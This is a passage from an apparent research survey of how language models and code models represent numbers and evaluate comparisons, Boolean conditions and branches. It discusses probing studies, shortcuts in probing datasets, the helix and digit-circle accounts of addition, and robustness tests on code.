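Word pieces could plausibly explain the gap between BERT and ELMo, but this has not been tested, since the two models also differ in architecture and training. BERT's results on decimals are consistent with the explanation. For numbers up to 999.9, it scored 51% on list maximum, against 75% for the trained character network. The results also depend on the form of the probe. On 0–999, a linear regression on BERT's embeddings had an error of 64, more than twice that of the three-layer network used for the figures above.

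An embedding may contain more information about numbers than a low score in this study suggests. In one condition, Wallace and colleagues gave the probe the number itself, on a logarithmic scale, and the probe still scored only 68% on list maximum for the largest range and had a decoding error of 276. Word2vec's error was also larger for a single number (333) than for the sum of two (210), although the sum should be harder. So some of the error must come from the difficulty of training the probe.

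### Outside the training range

All these scores are for test numbers within the training range. When Wallace and colleagues tested numbers outside that range, the probes mostly failed. The decoding probe was trained on integers from −500 to 500. For larger numbers, its answers stayed close to the largest training value on BERT, and on word2vec they fell as the numbers rose.

The probe may be at fault, because neural networks have trouble outputting values beyond those in their training data. But that would not explain why performance also fell on list maximum, which only asks for a position from one to five. With training numbers from 0 to 150 and test numbers from 151 to 160, accuracy was 65% for ELMo, 35% for BERT and 19% for GloVe. GloVe's result is no better than guessing, so what the probe learned from its embeddings of numbers up to 150 did not help with larger ones. With test numbers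 up to 200, ELMo fell to 38% and BERT to 14%. A character-level recurrent network trained with the probe still reached 82%, so the task was feasible.

Training on larger numbers can reduce this failure. Wallace and colleagues trained NAQANet on an extra copy of each relevant passage with moderately larger numbers, and its score on superlative questions with even larger numbers doubled. For code models, this suggests varying the range of numbers used to train the probe before concluding that a model has no general scale.

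### From numerals to programs

None of the models in this study is a code model. The probes also did the comparing and adding themselves, so a successful addition probe is not evidence that BERT adds. The list maximum task needs only a small network. For Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), a set of reverse-engineering exercises, researchers trained a network with one attention layer to do the task perfectly on digits from 0 to 9, and a network with two attention layers to do it on numbers up to 99.

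Early probes of code models tested abilities other than numeracy and logic. In their paper on CodeBERT, Feng and colleagues use "probing" to mean a multiple-choice test in which the model picks a hidden token from a few candidates. CodeBERT chose the right code token 82–91% of the time, depending on the programming language, and 51–66% of the time when it had only the preceding context. This test measures the model's predictions, and a model can often choose a plausible token without working out any value. Troshin and Chirkova trained probes instead in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*. They found information about syntax and identifiers in code models, but reported that the models may fail to recognize when two programs are semantically equivalent.

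Baltaji and Thakkar (2023) studied this question directly in code models in *Probing Numeracy and Logic of Language Models of Code*, a six-page paper presented at a workshop on interpretability and robustness in neural software engineering in Melbourne in May 2023. In the keynote of the same session, Pradel (2023) warned of code models that are right for the wrong reason. Later researchers have cited Baltaji and Thakkar's paper as evidence that code models understand the logic of code. However, the paper's public bibliographic records contain no abstract and list no models, tasks or scores, so they can't be used to check that claim or to compare the results with those of Wallace and colleagues.

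### Building the probing sets

The value of such a result depends heavily on how the researcher builds the labelled examples. The researcher can build most of the useful tasks from copies of the running example, labelled from their execution logs. The list maximum task needs one extra line of code, such as `m = max([7, 3, 5, 2, 6])`.

| Task | Where to probe | Label for the original program | Shortcut |
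|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a number | the `7` in `a = 7` | 7 | use only the length and first digit |
| List maximum | the end of the list | first position | pick the largest first digit |
| Comparison | the end of `a > b` | true | count digits |
| Conjunction | the colon after the condition | true | ignore `b != 0` |
| Result of the program | the last token | `c` = 4 | always answer 0 |

The last shortcut, always answering 0, is right for about 51% of programs, because the second branch runs that often when `a` and `b` are between 0 and 99. A researcher should report accuracy separately for programs that take the first branch, where this shortcut is always wrong.

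For comparisons, how well the length shortcut works depends on how the researcher samples the numbers. If numerals of one, two, three and four digits are equally common, a probe that only checks which numeral is longer, and answers "false" when they are equally long, is right about 88% of the time. If every integer from 0 to 9,999 is equally likely, most numerals have four digits and the same probe is right about 59% of the time. Using only four-digit numbers removes this shortcut but leaves another, since a probe that compares only the first digits and guesses when they match is right 94% of the time. Using numbers that are close together, as Wallace and colleagues did for their lists, works better because the first digits often match and the probe then needs the later ones.

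If `p` and `q` are independent and each is true half the time, `p and q` is false in 75% of cases, so a probe can reach 75% accuracy by always answering "false". Balancing the labels lowers that score to 50%, but a probe that reads `p` and ignores `q` then scores 83%. The problem is worse in the running example, where `a > b` has the same truth value as the whole condition in 99% of programs because `b` is rarely 0. A probe with near-perfect accuracy on this set might therefore contain no information about the conjunction.

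Reporting accuracy separately for each combination of operands would expose the problem. A probe that uses only `p` is wrong whenever `p` is true and `q` is false. In the running example, these are the programs with a positive `a` and `b = 0`. Random sampling produces few of them, so the researcher would need to generate many more. Expressions made of literals allow a different shortcut. If `and` is the only operator, an expression is false whenever it contains the word `False`, so the set should also include `or` and `not`.

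Variables add a step because the model must look up the values in `a > b`, whereas `7 > 3` already contains them. But if `a` always comes before `b` in both the assignments and the comparison, a probe can succeed by comparing the program's first two numerals, without relying on any link between names and values. Putting `b = 3` before `a = 7` in half the programs removes this shortcut, as does adding a third variable that the condition never uses.

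Another check uses pairs of programs that differ in one number and have opposite labels. Changing `a = 7` to `a = 2` reverses the condition but leaves nearly all the text unchanged, so a probe that depends on the surrounding text will give both programs the same answer. *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023) applied tests with flipped labels to general models reasoning about tables, and found that the models often got their answers from artefacts of the dataset. In *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Johnson, Mak and colleagues paired a task on the value of number words with one on whether a number word is grammatical. This is another good control because it separates how numbers are written from what they denote.

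### What small models could establish

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes CodeBERT, a code model of the early 2020s, as a 12-layer encoder with the same architecture as the text model RoBERTa-base. If a linear probe tested on a set free of these shortcuts could decode comparisons from CodeBERT, and did much worse on an untrained copy, that would show that learning to fill gaps in code is enough to produce a usable encoding of the comparison, even in a small network not trained on execution results. This would be a significant finding, though it would leave open whether CodeBERT uses the encoding.

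The conclusion would be weaker if researchers had trained CodeBERT itself on the task. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) introduced eight reasoning tasks for text models, including comparison and conjunction, to separate what a model learned in its original training from what it learns from a test's own training examples. Selectivity is motivated by a similar concern.

Low scores would have established less, because they could result from word-piece tokenization, a poorly trained probe or the size of the model, and they would not carry over to later models. Probes on newer general language models have found much better numeracy than Wallace and colleagues found in BERT. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) report linear probes that rank pairs of numerals with over 90% accuracy. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in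 Language Models* (2025) finds highly accurate representations of numbers across different models.

Larger models have also replaced the code models of that period. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) uses CodeBERT as a standard baseline alongside the much larger DeepSeekCoder V2 Lite. Research on execution prediction has moved on to models that write out their reasoning before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025).

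## How numbers are encoded and added

Wallace and colleagues' probes recovered numbers from vectors but did not show how the vectors encode them. Later papers have proposed several forms for larger models. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) places each number along a line. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) finds each decimal digit of a number on its own circle. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) fits a helix, which combines a line with several circles. All three studies used general language models.

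### Three codes for 375

In the formulas below, h is the hidden state at the number's last token, and w, b, P and C are weights that the researchers fit.

| Account | Formula | Code for 375 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | w·h + b = log₂ x | 8.55 |
| Digit circles | Ph = (cos 36°d, sin 36°d), with a separate P for each digit d | 3: (−0.31, 0.95); 7: (−0.31, −0.95); 5: (−1, 0) |
| Helix | h = C·B(x), where B(x) contains x and the pair cos(360°x/T), sin(360°x/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 375; (−1, 0); (1, 0); (−1, 0); (0, −1) |

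On a digit circle, neighbouring digits are 36° apart and 9 is next to 0. On the helix, a circle with period T completes a turn every T numbers. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, the one with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 100 gives the last two digits. The numbers 275 and 375 have the same positions on all four circles, so only the linear term separates them. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix only to numbers from 0 to 99, so the helix code for 375 is an extrapolation. Their analysis suggests that GPT-J, one of their models, represents three-digit numbers differently.

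Digit circles and the helix are harder to tell apart than they look. For the last digit, they are identical. For the tens digit, going from 379 to 380 moves 36° on the digit circle but only 3.6° on the helix's circle with period 100. But rotating the period-100 circle by 16.2° puts every number within 16.2° of the correct point for its tens digit, and the points for neighboring digits are 36° apart. A linear probe can learn this rotation, so it could recover the tens digit perfectly from a model that has no separate code for it.

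### Testing the codes

Zhu and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 (7B and 13B) and Mistral 7B questions of the form "What is the sum of a and b?", using numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They trained linear regressions to predict log₂ of each number from the hidden states. The correlation between predicted and true values was very high, but in every layer fewer than half the predictions came within 1% of the true number. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because all nine lengths were equally common, so a probe that detected only the number of digits would explain about 99% of the variance in the logarithms. In the first layer of LLaMA-2 7B, the predictions fell into bands according to length, but by layer 10 they were much closer to the true values.

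To test whether the model uses this line, Zhu and colleagues shifted Mistral's hidden states along the probe's direction in six consecutive layers. With the best choice of layers, the model's answer increased in 73% of cases, well above their baselines. This links the direction to the size of the answer, though not to its exact value.

Another intervention by Zhu and colleagues fits the idea of separate digits better. Mistral's tokenizer gives each digit its own token. For 5678 + 1234, they replaced the hidden state at one digit of the first number with the state at the same position from a run in which that number was 9999. The model then answered as if only that digit had changed to 9. Replacing the state at the 5 gave 10,912, which is 9678 + 1234, and replacing the state at the 7 gave 6,932, which is 5698 + 1234.

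Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B single numbers up to 2,000 with no surrounding question. They trained their probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200. From layer 3 on, the probes recovered every decimal digit for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In most other bases, accuracy was at most about 20%. Probes that read the whole number from a single circle were right less than 1% of the time, but this is weak evidence against such a circle, because neighbouring numbers would be only 0.18° apart.

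The Llama result is stronger evidence of learning than the Mistral one. Llama 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its input doesn't show that 375 contains a 7. It must have learned the digits from how people use numbers in text. Mistral receives the digits separately and only has to combine them. At Llama's best layer, the same probes also recovered 68.6% of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty" when they were written as words.

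Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses the circles. They gave it prompts such as `375+0=` and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which adds 5 to the digit, or subtracts 5 if it is 5 or more. Rotating the tens circle should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An equivalent intervention on a line succeeded less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva suggest that the exact success rate is modest because the model may hold other codes for the number, or because some information had already moved to other positions. A helix would also lower the rate, since rotating one circle leaves the linear term at 375.

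Kantamneni and Tegmark worked with sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of them correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Because the helix formula predicts the hidden state itself, they could insert its predictions into a running model. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. (The score is the value the model gives each possible next token before the softmax.) These are the rises at the best layer:

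| Inserted at the first number | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| Actual hidden state | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine directions in which the hidden states vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Removing the helix from the hidden state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole hidden state. Results for the helix and the circles alone differed only slightly, which suggests that the line contributes little to these sums.

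### Evidence from wrong answers

A model's mistakes give separate evidence about how it encodes numbers. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. If a model stored the total as a position on a line, noise would mostly produce near misses such as 831 or 834. If it stored each digit separately, noise would produce answers with one wrong digit, such as 633 or 823.

Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to solve 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last. Llama writes any answer up to 999 as one token, so these errors don't come from writing out digits one at a time. Comparisons gave a similar result. The model identified the larger of two numbers 94% of the time when they differed only in the last digit and 92% of the time when they differed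 only in the hundreds digit, although the gap was a hundred times as large in the second case.

Other models make similar errors. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that multiples of 10 made up 93% of errors for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2, 87% for PaLM-2 and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

This is evidence against a line as the main source of exact answers, but it doesn't show whether the model uses digit circles or a helix. On a helix, the circle with period 10 can be right while the model's estimate of size is off by ten. Sums just above a multiple of 100 could show which one the model uses. If the correct answer is 103, an estimate that is ten too low gives 93, which has two wrong digits, while an error in one digit gives something like 113 or 193.

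A missed carry is another possible cause of such errors. *Close enough?*, a 2026 investigation of multiplication errors, cites an account in which noise pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether missed carries explain GPT-J's addition errors. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Missed carries should make answers ten too low mainly when the last digits add up to ten or more, but such sums were not significantly more common among the ten-too-low errors than among other errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J more likely goes wrong when it converts the total into a token.

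### Adding 36 and 59

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds two numbers with the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. The algorithm adds the numbers' angles on each circle.

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, same as 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, same as 180° | it ends in 5 |
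| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | its last two digits are 95 |

This procedure needs no carrying. A perfectly precise circle with period 100 would be enough for the last two digits, but an error of 1.8° puts 95 halfway to 94 or 96. The circle with period 10 tolerates an error ten times as large. A line has the same precision problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line that explained 99.7% of the variance in GPT-J's number representations, then added numbers by adding their positions along it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

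In GPT-J, the work happens in stages:

1. Attention, mostly in layers 9–14, copies the helices for 36 and 59 to the last token.
2. Feed-forward networks in layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for 95.
3. Feed-forward networks in layers 19–27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

The evidence for stage 2 is that a helix for the total, inserted at the last token, restores much of the right answer's score. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the rotation itself. They suspect that the network uses an identity such as

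cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The identity multiplies a feature of one number by a feature of the other, so a linear probe can't compute the total's position on a circle from separate copies of the operands, just as it can't compute `p != q` from separate copies of two Boolean variables. It can still compute the total's size from the separate operands.

To see how the circles select an answer, suppose each one adds a wave to the scores that peaks at the total, and all four waves have equal weight:

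score(n) = Σ cos(360°(n − 95)/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

| Candidate n | Score |
|---|---|
| 95 | 4.00 |
| 94 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 4.00 |

The nearest number, 94, scores much lower than 95, while the numbers ten away score nearly as high, which matches GPT-J's errors. The circles can't distinguish 95 from 195, so the model also needs an estimate of size. In GPT-J's actual scores, the most common dominant period is 10. The scores also tend to fall as the numbers rise, which would explain why answers ten too low are more common than answers ten too high.

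Zhou and colleagues found a similar combination of waves in GPT-2-XL, which they had trained further on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% right. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different periods, and called these waves Fourier features. Among the fast waves (those with periods of about 10 or less), the strongest had periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. They then removed either the slow waves or the fast ones from parts of the network and measured the model's accuracy.

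| Removed from | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feed-forward networks | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without the slow waves in the feed-forward networks, the model's answers were typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100, but without the fast waves in attention, they were wrong by less than 6. So in this model, the feed-forward networks estimate the size of the answer, and attention plays a large part in computing the last digit. In GPT-J, attention mostly copies the operands and the feed-forward networks combine them, so the two models probably divide the computation differently.

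The fast waves come from ordinary training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on sums from scratch, they found no fast waves, and accuracy reached only 94.4%. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached 54%, but with fixed token embeddings from a text-trained model it reached 100% in all five runs. Training on text had thus produced an encoding of numbers that a new network could use for addition.

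### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of many simple rules, rather than a single procedure like the Clock algorithm. They traced prompts such as `226-68=` in two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce the right answer, and they could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. One neuron, for example, responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or lies in a certain range. Each rule makes a small contribution, and together they give the correct answer, 158, the highest score.

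They tested the account by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Prompts the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than prompts it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of rules. On the prompts it got wrong, those neurons gave the right answer a smaller total boost. This agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark's conclusion that GPT-J's errors arise late, when the model scores the possible answers.

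Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computations of a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A press account quoted by a forum user, I Cast Fist, describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path adds rough values and arrives at about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. A blogger's review of the paper describes the second path as a lookup table, with a feature that is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9. The rough path can be imprecise because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95.

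### Do the accounts conflict?

Some of the disagreement comes from the probes. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) attributes the low precision in earlier studies to unsuitable probes. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, support this with a probe built from waves that chooses among the values 0 to 999. They tested it in ordinary sentences, on numbers left out of its training, and it was right more than 90% of the time in most layers of six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Pushing hidden states towards the wave pattern for the right answer also corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, though only with the best settings for each layer. The exact value is therefore available in these models, in a form that Zhu and colleagues'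 regression was poorly suited to extract.

There is also evidence for the line. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that the logarithm of a number explains 55–63% of the variation in the distances between number representations, while digit count explains 8–15%. This comparison does not test digit circles, because digit count is only the length of the numeral. A model can plausibly have both a line and circles, with most of the variation along a line of rough size and smaller periodic features for exact answers.

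The Clock algorithm and the bag of heuristics also overlap. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to answers from 150 to 180 could be following part of a slow wave. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, they kept about 75% of the performance. Researchers still dispute whether one procedure covers all pairs of numbers. The evidence for the Clock algorithm is strongest in GPT-J and weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B have patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

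Tokenizers probably account for further differences. GPT-J has single tokens for numbers up to 361, Pythia-6.9B up to 557 and Llama 3 up to 999. In 2024, Levy and Geva described Llama's scheme as the common choice, shared by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-9B use one token per digit, so they need an extra step to combine the digits. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* finds that a one-layer network adds numbers in parallel streams, one per digit. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for models with single-digit tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that the tokenizer determines whether periodic features appear in models trained on addition from scratch. It also finds these features in all the language models it compares, but only some training conditions make them easy for a linear probe to use.

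In Llama 3.2 1B, Štefánik and colleagues could recover the preceding three-digit piece of a multi-token number from its last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the piece five tokens back.

### Numbers in programs

These experiments tested general language models, mostly on bare sums, so they leave open whether code models represent numbers the same way. Llama 3 is the closer comparison for a code model with three-digit tokens, and Mistral for one that splits numbers into digits. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on templated arithmetic did not work on ordinary sentences, while probes trained on sentences worked on both. A probe trained on `36+59=` might therefore miss the 36 in `x[36]`, even if the model represents it well. Researchers studying code models should train probes on numbers inside programs.

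The Clock algorithm would compute `c = a - b` in the running example by subtracting the angle of `b` from the angle of `a`. On the circle with period 10, 7 is at 252° and 3 is at 108°, and the difference of 144° is the position of 4. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix worked almost as well as the actual hidden state when GPT-J subtracted 23. Their prompts supply the numbers directly, but in a program the model would first have to find the values of `a` and `b`.

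Integer division is the operation in these studies that most resembles code. GPT-J answered 97.8% of prompts such as `36//5=` correctly, but the helix explained this less well than it explained addition. Inserting the helix raised the right answer's score by 4.55. A polynomial raised it at least as much, and the nine main directions of variation raised it more (5.24). GPT-J therefore probably uses some other structure for this task. The test also left out negative numbers, whose quotients programming languages round differently. For example, `-7 // 2` is −4 in Python, while `-7 / 2` is −3 in C.

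List indices must be exact. If `x` has 1,000 items, `x[999]` returns the last one and `x[1000]` raises an error, but 999 and 1,000 would count as the same under Zhu and colleagues' 1% tolerance.

Floating-point numbers raise a different problem, because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false, so a model that added the decimal digits perfectly would wrongly predict true. Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers and left fractions to later work.

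A researcher could use hexadecimal numerals, which are written in base 16, to test whether a model's encoding represents a number's value or its written digits. `0x1F` is 1·16 + 15 = 31 and `0x2F` is 47, so a final `F` shows that a number is odd but doesn't determine whether its last decimal digit is 1, 7 or another odd digit. The researcher could train digit probes on decimal numerals and apply them to `0x1F`. If the probes returned 3 and 1, the model would have mapped `0x1F` and `31` to the same number.

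## Boolean expressions, comparisons and branches

Besides representing 7 and 3 well, a model following the example program has to judge that `a > b` is true, combine this with the truth of `b != 0`, choose the first branch, and use that branch to work out that `c` is 4. "Logic" covers all four of these abilities, and a model can have one without the next.

A wrong answer often doesn't reveal which ability failed. With `a = 7` and `b = 3`, a model that misjudges `a > b`, one that misapplies `and` and one that picks the wrong branch will all answer 0. Two mistakes can also cancel, since a model that judges the condition false but follows the first branch anyway will answer 4. Three pairs of inputs are enough to separate some simple, systematic mistakes:

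| What the model does | (7, 3) | (3, 7) | (7, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads `a > b` backwards | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Ignores `b != 0` | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Swaps the branches | 0 | −4 | 7 |
| Always follows the first branch | 4 | −4 | 7 |
| Picks the right branch but returns `a` instead of `a - b` | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Most published experiments test several of these abilities at once, and most measure what models write instead of probing their hidden states.

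### Judging one comparison

Yuchi and colleagues' linear probes ranked bare numerals accurately in general models, but a model can still misjudge a comparison inside a program. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked Qwen2.5-Coder to predict the output of a function that starts with a set containing only 1 and adds numbers while `len(arr) < n`. With `n = 1`, the loop should not run, because 1 is not less than 1. The model wrote that the loop would run once, then added 2 to the set and answered 3, which follows from that mistake. After being told only that its answer was wrong, it evaluated `1 < 1` as false and gave the right output.

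Models can also make mistakes like this and still give the right answer. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts read the models' explanations and found that models trained for code reached correct outputs through flawed reasoning in 10–50% of cases, depending on the model.

They also tested whether nine models, including Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5.2, kept their predictions when a program was rewritten without changing its behaviour. One of the five rewrites mirrors each comparison, which would turn the example's condition into `b < a and 0 != b`. Another swaps the two branches and puts `not` in front of the condition. Models often changed their predictions, in up to 70% of cases. The largest drops came from unrolling loops rather than mirroring comparisons, and renaming variables also had large effects throughout.

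Probes for the truth value itself would be more direct evidence. Baltaji and Thakkar's logic tasks come closest by name, but the public record of their work contains no scores. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on programs, including some with conditionals, but they looked for the program's final answer, not the truth of the condition.

### Combining truth values

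The most detailed account of how a language model combines truth values comes from logic problems in English. *A Implies B* (2024) examines three general models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, on problems like this one:

If A or B is true, then so is C. If D is true, then so is E. A and D are true, and B is false. Is C true?

The models had to write a short proof, which here begins with "A is true". To write even the first word, a model must find the rule about C, look up the facts that rule depends on, and choose the fact that settles the question. To trace how the models produce this word, the researchers ran each problem again with the question changed from C to E, which calls for a different first word, and copied parts of the second run into the first.

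In Gemma-2-9B they found four groups of attention heads that matter:

1. Some heads find the rule that the question asks about.
2. Others move this information to the last token of the prompt.
3. A third group attends to the relevant facts.
4. The last group attends to the variable that should begin the proof.

The researchers let only the 13 heads in these groups behave normally and froze every other head at its value from the run about E. The model still favoured the right word by 94% of its usual margin. When they also froze the group that finds the rule, the margin reversed almost completely, and the model favoured the answer to the other question. Freezing the group that attends to the facts left 17% of the margin.

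This is strong evidence that the model uses these heads, but for the two smaller models it is weaker evidence about combining truth values. The researchers tested those models only on "or", and to begin a proof about "A or B" a model needs only to find one of the two that is true, without computing the value of the whole expression. Gemma-2-27B provides better evidence because it also handled "and". It has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or", and swapping the two words changed those heads in a way that strongly affected the answer. On the full set of problems, this model wrote a correct proof 86% of the time.

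Another difference limits how far the result applies to code. The rule "A or B implies C" leaves C undetermined when A and B are both false, whereas a false condition in a program determines what happens next by selecting the `else` branch.

All three models did little with the rules and facts until they reached the question, which the researchers call lazy reasoning. If a code model treats a program the same way, a probe at the colon after `a > b and b != 0` might find no truth value, even though the model works it out later, when a question about `c` requires it. An experimenter would therefore need to probe the end of the question as well as the colon before concluding that the truth value is missing. In contrast, when small three-layer networks were trained only on these logic problems, a linear probe could already recover part of the answer from their second layer.

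### Choosing the branch

A model can understand a condition and still connect it to the wrong branch. *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2024) tests this connection with Counterfactual Analysis for Programming Concept Predicates (CACP). A predicate here is a statement about parts of a program, for example that the value read on one line can be the value assigned on another. CACP changes a program in a way that should not affect a model that understands the concept, then checks whether the model performs worse.

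The task is code completion. Hooda and colleagues took correct solutions to programming problems, rewrote them, and cut the original and the rewritten version at the same place. They gave the model the problem description and the first part of the code, had it write the rest, and used unit tests to check whether the completed program was correct.

To test branches, they negated the condition of an `if` statement and exchanged its two bodies. The example's condition becomes

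`if a <= b or b == 0:`

and the cut comes right after it. A model that completes the original should write `c = a - b` first, and a model that completes the rewritten version should write `c = 0` first. Other rewrites reordered independent statements, gave variables random names or shuffled their existing names, and renamed a variable from its second assignment onwards.

For each model they counted the pairs in which one version passed its tests and the other failed, and left out the pairs in which both failed. These are some of the rates on CodeContests, the harder of their two groups of problems:

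| Model | Negated condition, swapped branches | Random variable names | Reordered statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (general) | 29.5% | 23.8% | 9.3% |
| Code Llama 13B (the same model, trained further on code) | 32.5% | 21.5% | 7.5% |
| StarCoder (code) | 30.9% | 16.9% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4, late 2023 (general) | 14.9% | 11.3% | 5.1% |

On the easier problems, from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks, the rates for swapped branches ranged from 6.0% for GPT-4 to 25.2% for Llama 2 7B. These problems provided only 103 pairs, so small differences between models mean little.

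Hooda and colleagues conclude that the models lack understanding of control flow and data flow. They describe the rates as drops in accuracy, but the rates count changes in both directions. If ten of a hundred pairs go from passing to failing and ten others go from failing to passing, the rate is 20% and the accuracy is unchanged. The columns are also hard to compare because the branch test cuts the program at the `if`, wherever it appears, while the other tests cut off only the last quarter. Cutting earlier raises the rate by itself. For StarCoder with random names, the rate rose from 12.4% to 18.7% when the cut moved from the last fifth of the program to around the middle.

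In a second, more informative analysis, Hooda and colleagues counted how often each comparison operator occurs in StarCoder's training data and measured what happened when the rewrite replaced one operator with its opposite.

| Operators | How much more common the first is | Drop when the first becomes the second | Drop when the second becomes the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `==` and `!=` | 3.9 times | 13.2% | 7.4% |
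| `>` and `<=` | 3.8 times | 16.9% | 1.5% |
| `<` and `>=` | 2.2 times | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The rewrite changes the logic in the same way in both directions, so a model that used only the condition's meaning should lose about as much performance either way. StarCoder lost more whenever the rarer operator replaced the more common one, which suggests that it relied partly on familiar pairings of conditions and bodies. The analysis covers one model and three pairs of operators. Programmers may also use the rarer operators in simpler programs, so frequency might not fully explain the difference.

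Training on code did not clearly help with branches. Code Llama 13B had a lower rate than Llama 2 13B on the easier problems (16.6% against 20.0%) but a higher rate on CodeContests. With random variable names, Code Llama had lower rates on both sets of problems.

CACP never requires a model to evaluate a condition for particular inputs. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) tested that ability by giving ten models a method and its input and asking which branches the method would take. It classified problems as simpler or more complex by a vote among nine measures, including the number of compound conditions and the depth of nesting. Performance on branches was 48.6% lower on the complex problems, the largest drop among the four tasks. The drops were 37.4% for predicting inputs, 36.2% for outputs and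 20.9% for loops. The models had the most trouble with nested constructs in every task.

Weaker logic is only one possible reason for such a large drop. A complex program usually has more branches, so the chance of getting them all right falls even if accuracy per branch stays the same. At 95% per branch, a model gets three branches right 86% of the time and twelve branches 54% of the time. Complex programs also call other methods and use unfamiliar objects, and a model that gets a value wrong will misjudge any condition that depends on it.

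### Carrying the consequence forward

A branch's condition continues to matter inside the branch. On the line `c = a - b`, for example, `b` cannot be 0. Programmers use the same pattern to guard against missing values. In Python, a search that finds nothing often returns `None`, and code that treats `None` as an ordinary value will fail. A variable that may hold `None` is called nullable. After `if x is not None:`, `x` is safe to use inside the branch but is still nullable outside it.

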